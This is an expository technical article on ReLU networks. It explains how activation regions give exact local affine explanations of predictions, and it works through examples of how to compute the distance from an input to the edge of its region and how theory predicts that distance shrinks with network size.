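# The size of activation regions around real inputs, and how far exact local explanations of ReLU networks hold

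## ReLU networks, activation regions and exact local explanations

A ReLU network is a neural network that alternates two operations. The first multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and adds a constant to each result. The second, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), applies max(0, u) to each number u, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes ReLU as the most common activation function, the nonlinear step between one layer of a network and the next.

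A large network can have millions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why a particular image got a particular score. In a ReLU network, however, almost every input lies inside a region where the whole network is a single affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The weights in that sum explain the prediction for that input exactly. This explanation is only guaranteed to be exact within the region, which may be small.

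### From layers to one affine function

A ReLU network with two hidden layers takes as input a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The first layer computes W₁x + b₁, where W₁ is a matrix of weights and b₁ is a list of constants called biases. Each entry of the result is the pre-activation of one neuron. A neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive and off when it is negative. ReLU keeps the values of the neurons that are on and replaces the others with zero. The second layer does the same to the first layer's output, using W₂ and b₂. A last step applies W₃ and b₃ without ReLU to give the network's output, usually one score per class.

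Without ReLU the layers would collapse into one, because an affine function of an affine function is again affine. ReLU prevents the collapse, but all it ever does to a number is multiply it by 1 or by 0. For a given input, one can therefore record the state of the first layer in a diagonal matrix D₁, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and write the layer's output as D₁(W₁x + b₁). With D₂ for the second layer, the whole network becomes

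f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = Ax + c, where

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

A and c define the local affine map. Each extra layer adds one weight matrix and one 0/1 matrix to the product A, and one term to the constant c. Training fixes the weights and biases, so only the 0/1 matrices depend on the input.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) illustrates this with a small network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The first-layer pre-activations are x₁, x₂ and −x₂. Applying ReLU to these gives p, q and r, and the second-layer pre-activations are −p + q − r, q and r. ReLU is applied to each of these too, and the output is the first result minus the second plus the third.

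For the input (3, 4), the first layer computes 3, 4 and −4 and passes on 3, 4 and 0. The second layer computes 1, 4 and 0, and the output is 1 − 4 + 0 = −3. The neurons' on/off states, read in order, form the input's activation pattern, 110110. Multiplying the matrices for this pattern gives A = (−1, 0) and c = 0, so the six-neuron network computes −x₁ on inputs with this pattern.

The last neuron here has a pre-activation of exactly zero, which Stargalla and colleagues count as off and *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) counts as on. The choice changes only the label, because the neuron outputs zero either way.

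### Activation regions and complete linear regions

An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. These inputs have the same D₁ and D₂, so they have the same local affine map. For the pattern 110110, the conditions simplify to x₁ > 0 and x₂ > x₁, which define a wedge between the vertical axis and the diagonal. The output is −x₁ throughout that wedge.

The wedge is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Every activation region of every ReLU network is convex, and the proof goes layer by layer. A first-layer neuron is on where w·x + b > 0, which is one side of a flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more), and off on the other side. Each side is convex, and so is the overlap of any number of convex sets. Within that overlap the first layer's states are constant, so the second-layer pre-activations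 are affine functions of the input, and the boundaries between on and off are again flat. The same argument applies to each later hidden layer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove convexity this way and extend the result to any piecewise linear activation function.

The proof also gives an explicit description of the region, with one linear inequality per neuron. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) examines a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, trained on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each of its regions is defined by 3,072 such inequalities, plus two per pixel for the minimum and maximum permitted values, for a total of 4,640. Many are redundant because the others already imply them, but an input leaves its region as soon as it violates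 any one of them.

These flat cuts describe the region, but a neuron's switching surface may not follow them outside it. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, point out that a first-layer neuron switches along one hyperplane across the whole input space, whereas the switching surface of a neuron in a later layer bends where it meets that of a neuron in an earlier layer. In the six-neuron network, the first neuron of the second layer switches along the horizontal axis when x₁ is negative and along the diagonal when x₁ is positive. Its switching surface bends at the origin, where it meets the line on which the first-layer neuron for x₁ switches.

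Crossing an edge changes the activation pattern but need not change the affine function that the network computes. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, define a complete linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network has the same derivatives, and so the same affine map. The six-neuron network has seven activation regions, two of which are half-lines, but it computes only three affine functions: 0, −x₁ and −x₂. Three of the five two-dimensional regions share the formula −x₂ and together form one complete linear region. This region is not convex, because it contains (−4, −1) and (4, 3) but not their midpoint (0, 1), where the network outputs 0 and the formula would give −1.

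The literature often conflates activation regions with linear regions. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" and traced several small errors to the confusion. The distance from an input to the edge of its activation region is a lower bound on the distance at which the affine map changes, so an exact local explanation may hold beyond that edge.

How often an exact local explanation holds beyond its activation region depends on the weights. Hanin and Rolnick note that neighbouring regions can merge if ReLU outputs zero across an entire layer, or if the weights happen to give both regions the same affine function. They prove that, outside these cases, different activation regions have different gradients for all but a negligible set of weights. The weights of a trained, fully connected network should not fall in that set, although those of a hand-made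 network full of zeros and ones easily can. In the trained network, the explanation therefore nearly always changes at the edge of an activation region, but the proof sets no minimum on the size of the change.

### Exact local explanations

An exact local explanation of a prediction consists of the coefficients in A and the constant c, read off for the input in question. Each coefficient gives the change in the output per unit change in one input. As *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) notes, A is the Jacobian of the network in that region, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a single output it is the gradient, which standard software computes in one backward pass through the network. Nobody has to multiply the matrices out. With the gradient in hand, the constant is c = f(x) − Ax, and for any other input x′ in the same region

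f(x′) = f(x) + A(x′ − x)

holds exactly. Gradients were a popular form of explanation well before anyone attached regions to them, for instance as saliency maps that highlight influential pixels. For a general smooth function this formula is a first-order approximation that worsens with distance. In a ReLU network its error is zero up to the edge of the region.

Hanin and Rolnick use a well-known formula in which each input's coefficient is a sum over the routes through the network from that input to the output. A route counts only if every neuron along it is on, and it contributes the product of its weights. At (3, 4), x₁ has one such route, with product −1, and x₂ has two, with products 1 and −1, which cancel. The output in this region therefore depends only on x₁.

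Swapping the two values gives the input (4, 3). The first neuron of the second layer now has pre-activation −4 + 3 = −1, so it is off. This blocks the only path from x₁ to the output and one of the two from x₂, and the local affine map becomes −x₂. The output is still −3. The exact explanation gives all the weight to x₁ at the first input and to x₂ at the second, and each explanation is correct in its own region. Applying the first formula to the second input would give −4.

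In a classifier, the local explanation is exact for the class scores. Most classifiers convert those scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which is not piecewise linear. Within one region, the probabilities are therefore the softmax of an affine function of the input. The network is an ordinary linear classifier there, and any part of the decision boundary between two classes is flat.

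The derivation also applies to networks other than plain layered ones. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, is a fully connected network with many weights set to zero and others shared. Extra neurons can reproduce the skip connections of residual networks, which carry values past intermediate layers. Zhang and Wu add that batch normalisation, which rescales pre-activations, only re-parameterises the weights, and that max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, adds further linear inequalities. The derivation does not cover smooth activation functions. One can approximate them with straight pieces, but the explanation is then also approximate.

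The claim that such explanations are "exact and consistent" comes from Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. Their method, OpenBox, computes the activation pattern of each training input and, whenever the pattern is new, stores the linear classifier and its region. Their definition of exactness requires the stored collection to be mathematically equivalent to the network, and their definition of consistency requires similar inputs to have similar explanations. OpenBox is exact by construction, but it guarantees consistency only for inputs in the same region. Using networks with ten hidden neurons, Chu and colleagues compared the explanations of 600 test images with those of their nearest neighbours on each of two clothing-image tasks. The explanations were identical for about half the images.

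Later work has kept the strong language. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, derive feature importances from the same products of weight and activation matrices and present them as "ground truth" for judging approximate methods. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, doubt the practical use of single regions. They say a trained network may produce activation patterns that are nearly specific to one instance, which makes the explanations highly localised and hard to compare. They therefore group the patterns into a few larger regimes, giving up exactness.

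### Three ways to measure a change

The distance an input can move before its activation pattern changes determines which of these views fits a given network. That distance depends on which of three common measures, or norms, is used. Suppose an image has two pixels, and someone brightens the first by 0.3 and darkens the second by 0.4.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of the two-pixel change |
|---|---|---|
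| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 0.4 |
| ℓ₂ | Straight-line length | √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 |
| ℓ₁ | Sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |

The set of images within a given distance of the original is a ball in the chosen norm. For an image with two pixels, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ℓ₂ ball is a disc, and the ℓ₁ ball is a diamond. For the same radius, the diamond fits inside the disc, and the disc fits inside the square.

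The three numbers are close together with two pixels but can differ greatly in a larger image. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image changes by 0.01, the change measures 0.01 in ℓ∞, 0.28 in ℓ₂ and 7.84 in ℓ₁. A distance therefore means little without its norm, and distances in different norms cannot be compared directly.

The region radius of an input is the radius of the largest ball, centred on that input, that fits inside its activation region. For the input (3, 4) in the six-neuron network, the nearest edge is the diagonal, so the radius is 0.5 in ℓ∞, about 0.71 in ℓ₂ and 1 in ℓ₁. The explanation for a photograph in a network with thousands of neurons is exact in the same sense, and the question is how far from the photograph it holds.

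## Calculating how far an input is from the edge of its region

The region radius of an input can be calculated exactly from each neuron's distance from switching. This distance is the absolute value of the neuron's pre-activation at that input, divided by the fastest rate at which a change to the input can change the pre-activation. The region radius is the smallest such distance in the network.

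### The formula and its proof

Suppose a neuron has pre-activation z at the input x. The gradient g of z lists how fast z changes as each input value changes. If the input changes by δ, the pre-activation changes by g·δ (each entry of g times the matching entry of δ, added up), as long as no earlier neuron switches. The neuron switches when this change brings its pre-activation to zero.

The smallest change δ that brings z to zero depends on the norm used to measure it. Every norm has a dual norm, ‖g‖*, which is the largest value g·δ can take when δ has size 1. This is the most z can change per unit of distance, so the input must move at least |z| / ‖g‖* for z to reach zero. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) derives the distance to a flat surface in this way.

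| Norm for the distance | Dual norm of the gradient | Quickest way to switch the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (largest single change) | Sum of the entries, ignoring sign | Change every input by the same amount |
| ℓ₂ (straight-line length) | Straight-line length | Move along or against the gradient |
| ℓ₁ (sum of the changes) | Largest entry, ignoring sign | Change only the most influential input |

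With one such distance per neuron, the formula is

region radius = the minimum over all neurons i of |zᵢ| / ‖gᵢ‖*.

Lee and colleagues proved it for straight-line distance, and *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) proves it for every norm in the table. A neuron whose gradient is zero has the same pre-activation throughout the region, so it doesn't count toward the minimum.

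For first-layer neurons, the formula is the standard distance from a point to a hyperplane. A deeper neuron's gradient can change once an earlier neuron switches, but the gradients at x are enough to calculate the distance to the first switch because no gradient changes before then.

The first half of the proof shows that no neuron switches inside the ball of radius r around x, where r is the minimum in the formula. Any change δ of size less than r moves each first-layer pre-activation by at most ‖gᵢ‖* times the size of δ. This is less than |zᵢ|, so none of them reaches zero, and the first layer keeps its states throughout the ball. Second-layer pre-activations are therefore affine in the ball, with the gradients they have at x, and the same bound applies to them. The same argument then applies to each later layer in turn.

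To show that no larger ball fits, let k be the neuron with the smallest ratio, and choose the change δ of size r for which gₖ·δ = −zₖ. Along the straight path from x to x + δ, the pre-activation of neuron k shrinks steadily to zero. If no neuron switched just beyond x + δ, the same affine formula would still apply there and would give neuron k a pre-activation of the opposite sign. But then neuron k would have switched, so the activation pattern must change just beyond x + δ.

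### A network with three neurons

A small network with two inputs shows the calculation in full:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

z₃ = 2 ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) − 0.3

output = ReLU(z₃)

At the input (1, 0.5), z₁ and z₂ are both 0.5, and z₃ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. All three neurons are on, so each ReLU passes its value through unchanged, and the output throughout the region is

2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.3.

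The exact local explanation gives x₁ a coefficient of 1 and x₂ a coefficient of 3. These coefficients are also the gradient of z₃. The gradients of z₁ and z₂ follow from their definitions.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Gradient | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ₂ distance | ℓ₁ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 | 0.5 / √2 = 0.354 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 |
| z₂ | 0.5 | (1, −1) | 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 | 0.5 / √2 = 0.354 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 |
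| z₃ | 0.2 | (1, 3) | 0.2 / 4 = 0.05 | 0.2 / √10 = 0.063 | 0.2 / 3 = 0.067 |

The neuron z₃ is closest to switching in all three norms, so the region radius is 0.05 in ℓ∞, 0.063 in ℓ₂ and 0.067 in ℓ₁. The nearest point on the edge in straight-line distance is (0.98, 0.44), where the output reaches zero. The three radii are close because there are only two inputs. If a neuron's gradient were spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit image, its ℓ∞ distance would be 28 times smaller than its ℓ₂ distance.

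The region is a wedge that opens to the right from the point (0.575, 0.575). Its two edges lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where z₂ switches, and on the line x₁ + 3x₂ = 2.3, where z₃ switches. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where z₁ switches, is not an edge, because x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.15 everywhere in the wedge. Any path from an input in the region to such a line must cross an edge first, so the line is never nearer than the nearest edge, and including it in the minimum doesn't change the result.

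Large networks have many of these redundant surfaces. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) prove that for almost all weights, the regions of a fully connected network with d inputs have at most 2d faces on average, however many neurons the network has. Zhang and Wu's digit network has 784 inputs and 3,072 neurons, so its regions have at most 1,568 faces on average. At least about half of the neurons therefore contribute no face to an average region. Regions around real data may differ from this average, since regions containing training data tended to have more than 2d faces in all three datasets that Gaines and Bi tested.

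Finding which surfaces are real faces takes much more work than finding the nearest one. Both pairs of researchers solve a separate linear program for each neuron, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. They relax that neuron's inequality slightly and use the program to check whether the other inequalities still rule out every point that violates the original one. In the example, the smallest value of z₁ in the wedge is 0.15, so its inequality is redundant. Calculating the region radius doesn't require these checks.

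### Radius, reach, inradius and volume

The region radius is one of four common measures of a region's size. These measures can differ enormously for the same input, and so can the computation they require. The table gives their values for the example, using straight-line distance. The inradius and volume are for the part of the wedge where both inputs lie between 0 and 2, because the whole wedge is infinite.

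| Measure | Value in the example | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Region radius | 0.063 | The gradient of every neuron |
| Directional reach | 0.063, 0.79 or unlimited, depending on direction | A few passes through the network |
| Inradius | 0.50 | One linear program, with a constraint for every neuron |
| Volume (here, area) | 1.35 | Intractable to compute exactly in high dimensions |

**Directional reach.** In a direction u of length 1, each pre-activation changes at the rate gᵢ·u. The reach, or distance to the edge in that direction, is the smallest value of |zᵢ| / |gᵢ·u| among neurons whose pre-activations move towards zero. Moving against the output's gradient (1, 3) leads straight to the nearest edge, so the reach equals the radius, 0.063. Moving along the gradient raises z₁ and z₃ but lowers z₂, which reaches zero after a distance of 0.79, at (1.25, 1.25), where the output has risen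 from 0.2 to 2.7. In the direction (3, −1), z₁ and z₂ rise and z₃ stays at 0.2, so no neuron switches and the explanation stays exact however far the input moves.

How far the region extends in the gradient's direction matters to anyone who uses the gradient to change an output. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) defines the distance to the nearest boundary in that direction as the best step size that still guarantees an improvement.

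To find the distance from an input to the edge of its region in a given direction, Lee and colleagues try larger and larger steps until the activation pattern changes. They then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the edge until it is shorter than 10⁻⁷. They need to check only the endpoint of each step because the region is convex, so if the endpoint has the original pattern, every point between it and the input does too.

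In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) instead calculate every crossing along a line. Their algorithm, ExactLine, cuts the line wherever it crosses a switching point in the first layer, then cuts each piece in the same way for the next layer. Their example is a network of two neurons that scores loan applicants by age and income. One applicant is 20, earns $30,000 a year and expects to earn $50,000 by the age of 30. The neurons switch one third and two thirds of the way along that path. The exact explanation of the applicant's current score therefore holds until the applicant is 23 years and 4 months old and earns about $36,700. For a fixed number of layers, the work grows only polynomially with the width of the network. ExactLine often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

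**Inradius.** The largest ball in a region need not be centred on the input. Zhang and Wu find it by choosing a centre c and a radius r that solve this problem:

maximise r

subject to wᵢ·c + bᵢ − r‖wᵢ‖₂ ≥ 0 for every neuron i

and MIN + r ≤ c ≤ MAX − r for every input value.

Here wᵢ is the neuron's gradient, with its sign reversed if the neuron is off, and bᵢ is the constant that makes wᵢ·x + bᵢ equal to |zᵢ| at the original input x. Each neuron's constraint requires c to be at least r away from that neuron's switching surface. The last line keeps the ball within the permitted range of input values. The lengths ‖wᵢ‖₂ are fixed numbers, so the problem is linear in c and r and can be solved with a single linear program. If c is fixed at x and the last line is removed, the largest possible r is the region radius.

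In the example, the largest disc is centred near (1.5, 0.79), well away from the input at (1, 0.5). Its radius, the inradius, is about eight times the region radius, so using it as the range of the explanation at the input would badly overstate how far the explanation holds.

The inradius can also depend on the permitted range of inputs. Narrowing the range in the example from 0–2 to 0–1 cuts the inradius from 0.50 to 0.15 without changing any neuron. Without any limits, the wedge contains discs of every size. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) handles the same problem by restricting every coordinate to between −100 and 100 in its linear program for the regions where a classifier gives each class the highest score. In the two classification tasks that Gaines and Bi studied, regions containing data were unbounded more often than regions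 overall, although they examined only the last few layers of those networks, on compressed inputs with 5 or 10 dimensions.

**Volume.** Computing the exact volume of a region from its inequalities is #P-hard, as Zhang and Wu note, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast method for that. The inradius gives a lower bound on the volume, since the region contains a ball of that radius. Zhang and Wu use a distance as an informal substitute for volume. For each class, they find the point in the region that the network most confidently assigns to that class, and they record the distance from the original image to the furthest of these points.

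Even from a region's exact volume, we could learn little about how far an explanation holds. For example, the wedge has infinite area when the inputs are unrestricted, but its nearest edge is only 0.063 from the input.

Some researchers measure distances inside the network instead. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses the distance from a layer's representation to the switching surfaces of its neurons, measured in that layer's own space. For z₃ in the example, the previous layer outputs (0.5, 0.5) and the weights are (2, −1), so this distance is 0.2 / √5, or 0.089, compared with 0.063 in the input space. The two distances are equal for z₁ and z₂ because the first layer receives the input itself. In deeper layers they can differ by any factor, depending on how much the earlier layers stretch or shrink a change to the input.

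### Computing every neuron's gradient

The costly part of the radius formula is the gradients. One forward pass gives all the pre-activations, but standard backpropagation gives the gradient of only one neuron at a time, and a network may have thousands. Lee and colleagues obtain all the gradients exactly, without any backpropagation, in four steps:

1. Run the input through the network, and record every pre-activation and whether each neuron is on or off.
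2. Make a copy of the network with the same weights and biases, but replace each ReLU with multiplication by 1 if the neuron was on and by 0 if it was off.
3. Feed the copy D + 1 artificial inputs, where D is the number of input values. One is all zeros, and each of the others has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.
4. For each neuron, subtract its value on the all-zero input from its value on each of the others. The differences are the entries of its gradient.

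In the example, all three neurons are on, so the copy has no switches left. In the copy, z₃ is −2.3 on the input (0, 0), −1.3 on (1, 0) and 0.7 on (0, 1). Subtracting the first value from the other two gives the correct gradient, (1, 3). All three artificial inputs lie outside the region, but this does not matter because the copy is affine everywhere. On the same inputs, the original network computes z₃ as −0.3, −1.3 and −0.3, which would suggest an incorrect gradient of (−1, 0).

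The D + 1 passes can run in parallel. If running them in parallel added no time and each multiplication of a batch by a weight matrix took one unit of time, a network with M hidden layers would need 2M units. For the network of four 300-neuron layers that Lee and colleagues trained on digit images, that is 8 units, compared with 6,000 for backpropagating from each neuron in turn. The measured speedup was smaller. A training step that used all the gradients took about 0.027 seconds with the parallel method and 0.312 seconds with backpropagation, while an ordinary training step took 0.0013 seconds. The training loss that requires these gradients is separate from the calculation of the radius.

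For fully connected networks, a program can also compute the gradients layer by layer, from the input forward, multiplying each layer's weight matrix by the gradients of the active neurons in the previous layer. Croce and colleagues use these products and describe the overhead as small. The arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so the overhead is small only when the hardware can do most of the arithmetic in parallel. Lee and colleagues say the method is inefficient for convolutional layers because it requires writing out each convolution as a full matrix.

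Large images are therefore a problem for any of these methods. A colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 input values, and each neuron's gradient has that many entries. A program can build up each norm from successive batches of input values, so the passes need not all run at once, but their number stays the same. Lee and colleagues judged the calculation too demanding without a cluster of graphics processors. For an 18-layer network on such photographs, they compared gradients at sampled points instead of computing radii.

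The ℓ₁ radius can be calculated without gradients. In D dimensions, an ℓ₁ ball has 2D corners, each of which changes a single input value up or down by the full radius. Every other point in the ball is a weighted average of the corners, so if all the corners lie in a convex region, the whole ball does. Lee and colleagues therefore measure the directional reach towards each corner and take the smallest. In the example, the input can move right without limit, left by 0.2, up by 0.5 and down by 0.067, so the ℓ₁ radius is 0.067, which matches the formula.

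The same check is infeasible for ℓ∞ because an ℓ∞ ball has 2ᴰ corners, one for each combination of moving the input values up or down. A 784-pixel image would require about 10²³⁶ checks. The dual-norm formula avoids them because the worst corner for any given neuron is known in advance. It is the corner where every input value moves in the direction that pushes the neuron's pre-activation towards zero. For z₃ this means lowering both inputs by 0.05, which reduces the pre-activation by 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2. The formula uses the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries, so once the gradients are available, the ℓ∞ radius is as easy to compute as the ℓ₂ radius.

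A max-pooling unit over N values adds N − 1 inequalities, one for each value that could replace the current maximum. When one does, the affine map can change even if no ReLU neuron switches, so a program that checks only the ReLU neurons can overstate the radius. If the maximum is a, with gradient g, and another value is b, with gradient h, the distance to the boundary where the two are equal is (a − b) / ‖g − h‖*.

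Lee and colleagues advise replacing max-pooling with average-pooling or with convolutions that skip positions, neither of which adds inequalities. They did this in their 18-layer network before training it. Anyone building a network can do the same, but explaining a prediction from an existing network with max-pooling requires including the extra inequalities.

### When a switch leaves the explanation unchanged

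The formula finds the first change in the activation pattern, which does not always change the affine map. At the input (0.5, 0.2) in the three-neuron network, z₁ is −0.3, z₂ is 0.3 and z₃ is −0.6, so the last neuron is off and the output is zero. The region radius is 0.21 in ℓ₂, because both first-layer neurons switch at that distance. Neither switch affects the output while z₃ stays off, so the output remains zero and the explanation exact until the input has moved at least 0.38, the distance to the nearest point where z₃ switches on.

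The radius is therefore a lower bound on the range of the exact map, and here the range is almost twice as large. At the first input, (1, 0.5), the radius equals the range, because crossing the nearest edge turns z₃ off and changes the coefficients from (1, 3) to (0, 0).

The radius can also be too small because the formula includes changes that no valid input could undergo. For example, a pixel that is already black cannot get darker, but the formula includes that change. If the nearest point on the edge lies outside the range of valid images, the explanation holds for valid images out to a greater distance than the radius.

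Finding the full range of the exact map would require searching beyond the first edge. Jordan and colleagues' GeoCert algorithm searches this way to find the distance to the decision boundary. It starts in the input's own region and keeps a list of faces, ordered by distance from the input. It crosses the nearest face, adds the faces of the region on the other side, and continues until the nearest face on the list belongs to the decision boundary. The same search could instead stop at the first face beyond which the affine map differs, and the distance to that face would be the exact range. However, the search may have to visit exponentially many regions.

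No algorithm can avoid this difficulty for every network unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The range of the exact map is infinite exactly when the network computes a single affine function, so computing the range also determines whether the network has more than one linear region. Stargalla and colleagues proved that deciding this is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, although it is easy for networks with one. Computing the exact range is therefore also NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers.

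## What theory predicts for the size of regions

For networks with random weights, theory predicts that the distance from a typical input to the edge of its region shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of neurons. A proof shows that the average distance is at least a constant divided by N, but only a heuristic argument and measurements support the claim that it is not much larger.

### Worst-case and average numbers of regions

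Each neuron can at most cut every existing region in two, so a network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a known construction in which the number of regions grows exponentially. With one input, 3n + 4 neurons can produce a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth, so 64 neurons (n = 20) can produce about a million teeth. If the teeth evenly fill the interval from 0 to 1, no exact explanation holds for more than about a millionth of it.

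The sawtooth requires precisely chosen weights. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases, the number of linear pieces fell sharply. They therefore studied the average number of pieces in networks with random weights, as at the start of training.

Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for a network with N ≥ d neurons, a large enough d-dimensional cube contains on average at most (TN)ᵈ/d! activation regions per unit of volume. The constant T depends on the gradients and biases, but not directly on the number of layers. For Zhang and Wu's digit network, which has 784 inputs and 3,072 neurons, the bound with T = 1 is about 10⁸⁰⁴, while the worst case is about 10⁹²⁵.

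Even the smaller number is enormous, but the regions are not necessarily narrow. Cutting a 784-dimensional cube into ten slices along each axis produces 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, each still a tenth as wide as the cube. Estimating distances therefore requires a measure other than the number of regions.

### The boundary-volume theorem

Hanin and Rolnick's main theorem concerns the total size of the boundaries between regions. This size is a length for a network with two inputs, an area for three inputs, and a (d − 1)-dimensional volume for d inputs. Dividing it by the volume of the surrounding space gives the boundary density.

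Write a neuron's pre-activation as z(x) = s(x) + b, where b is its bias and s(x) is the weighted sum of its inputs. For random weights and biases and any bounded set K of inputs, the theorem states:

average boundary volume in K = Σ over neurons ∫ over K of E[ ‖g(x)‖₂ · ρ(−s(x)) · a(x) ] dx

E is the average over the random weights and biases, and g is the gradient of the pre-activation. The function ρ is the probability density of the neuron's bias, given the other weights and biases. The factor a(x) is 1 if the neuron can affect the output at x and 0 otherwise.

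With a single input, the formula follows from a short argument. The neuron switches where b = −s(x). As x moves a small distance dx, −s(x) sweeps across an interval of length |g|dx, and the bias lies in that interval with probability |g| · ρ(−s(x)) · dx. If s has a slope of 2 and the bias is uniformly distributed between −5 and 5, with density 0.1, the neuron switches 0.2 times per unit of distance on average, as long as −s(x) stays in that range. The coarea formula, a standard result in geometry, extends this argument to surfaces in higher dimensions.

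**Neuron gradients.** A neuron with a steeper pre-activation passes through more possible bias values, so it contributes more boundary. Hanin and Rolnick analyse the usual random initialisation for ReLU networks, in which the variance of each weight is 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. The average squared length of the gradient is then exactly 2 in every layer, because each new layer of weights doubles it and ReLU halves it by turning off half the neurons on average. Depth therefore doesn't make the gradients steeper, which is why the boundary volume doesn't grow exponentially as it does in the worst case.

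Region boundaries lie closer together when the biases are tightly concentrated. In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick show that multiplying every bias by the same constant rescales the whole pattern of regions around the origin. Doubling the biases doubles the width of every region without changing the number of regions, so region size depends on more than the number of neurons.

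**Whether the neuron can affect the output.** A neuron affects the output only if a path of neurons that are on connects it to the output. At initialisation, each neuron is on with probability ½, independently of the others, so the chance that a layer of 20 neurons is entirely off is about one in a million. In wide random networks, this factor is almost always 1.

If the average gradient length is at most G and the bias density is at most B, each neuron adds at most GB to the boundary density, so the total for N neurons is at most GBN. Hanin and Rolnick also prove a lower bound proportional to N for ReLU networks at initialisation, so the boundary density grows linearly with N.

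More recent work replaces these bounds with explicit values. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves that very wide random networks with one input have N linear regions on average, plus lower-order terms, where N is the number of neurons. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) derives the leading term of the average number of regions in any interval, and of the average boundary volume in higher dimensions. For a network with two layers of 64 neurons, the formula predicts 54.3 regions between −1 and 1, and simulations in the paper averaged 53.9.

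### From boundary volume to distance

The boundary density limits how many inputs can be close to a boundary. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere in a box K, and consider the inputs within a small distance ε of a boundary. They fill a thin tube that extends ε on either side of each boundary, so its volume is about 2ε times the boundary volume. Dividing by the volume of K gives

P(distance ≤ ε) ≤ 2GBNε.

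The average distance is at least ε times the probability that the distance exceeds ε, so

E[distance] ≥ ε(1 − 2GBNε).

The right-hand side is largest when ε = 1/(4GBN), which gives

E[distance] ≥ 1/(8GBN).

The full proof of the 1/N result also includes the extra volume around the edges and corners where flat pieces of boundary meet, which changes the constant but not the dependence on N.

The constant can make the bound very loose. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the biases had a standard deviation of 0.001, so their density peaked at about 399. With G = √2, the calculation above guarantees an average distance of only about 0.0002/N, but they measured distances close to 1/N. The bound is loose because it uses the peak bias density for every neuron, even though most weighted sums are far from zero, where the bias density is tiny.

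The bound is also one-sided. If the boundaries bunched together, their total volume could be large while most inputs remained far from any of them.

### Why the distance should be close to 1/N

The radius formula suggests why the average distance shouldn't be much larger than the lower bound's 1/N scaling. The region radius is the smallest of N distances, one per neuron. Suppose these distances are independent, and each has probability density q near zero. A given neuron's distance then exceeds a small value t with probability of about 1 − qt. All N exceed it with probability

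(1 − qt)ᴺ ≈ e^(−qNt),

and the average of the smallest distance is about 1/(qN). Doubling the number of neurons halves it.

For a wide random network with small biases, q has a simple value. Let r be the root-mean-square of the input values. Each pre-activation is then roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of √2 · r, and each gradient has a length of about √2. The distance for one neuron is therefore the absolute value of a normal variable with standard deviation r, which has a density of about 0.8/r at zero. This gives

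average region radius ≈ 1.25r/N.

For an image with r = 0.3 and a network with 3,072 neurons, the predicted ℓ₂ radius is about 0.00012.

Independence is plausible at initialisation, because the gradients of different neurons in a wide layer are only weakly correlated. After training, many neurons may respond to the same feature and switch in nearly the same place. They would then act like fewer neurons, and the radius would be larger than the heuristic predicts. The lower bound doesn't require independence, because average boundary volumes add up whether or not the neurons are related.

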